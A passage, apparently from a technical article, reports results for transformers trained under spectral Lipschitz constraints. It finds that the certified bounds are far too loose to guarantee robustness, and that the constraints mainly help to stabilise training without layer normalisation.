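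| Spectral cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify robustness to any perturbation of practical size. The bound is probably very loose, since the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. But the network could still have steep slopes that an attacker could find, even if its activations are small on ordinary text.

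The constraints made training more stable. The modified transformer diverged without weight limits but trained successfully with them, even though it had no layer normalisation. This benefit does not depend on a useful Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz constraints in transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.
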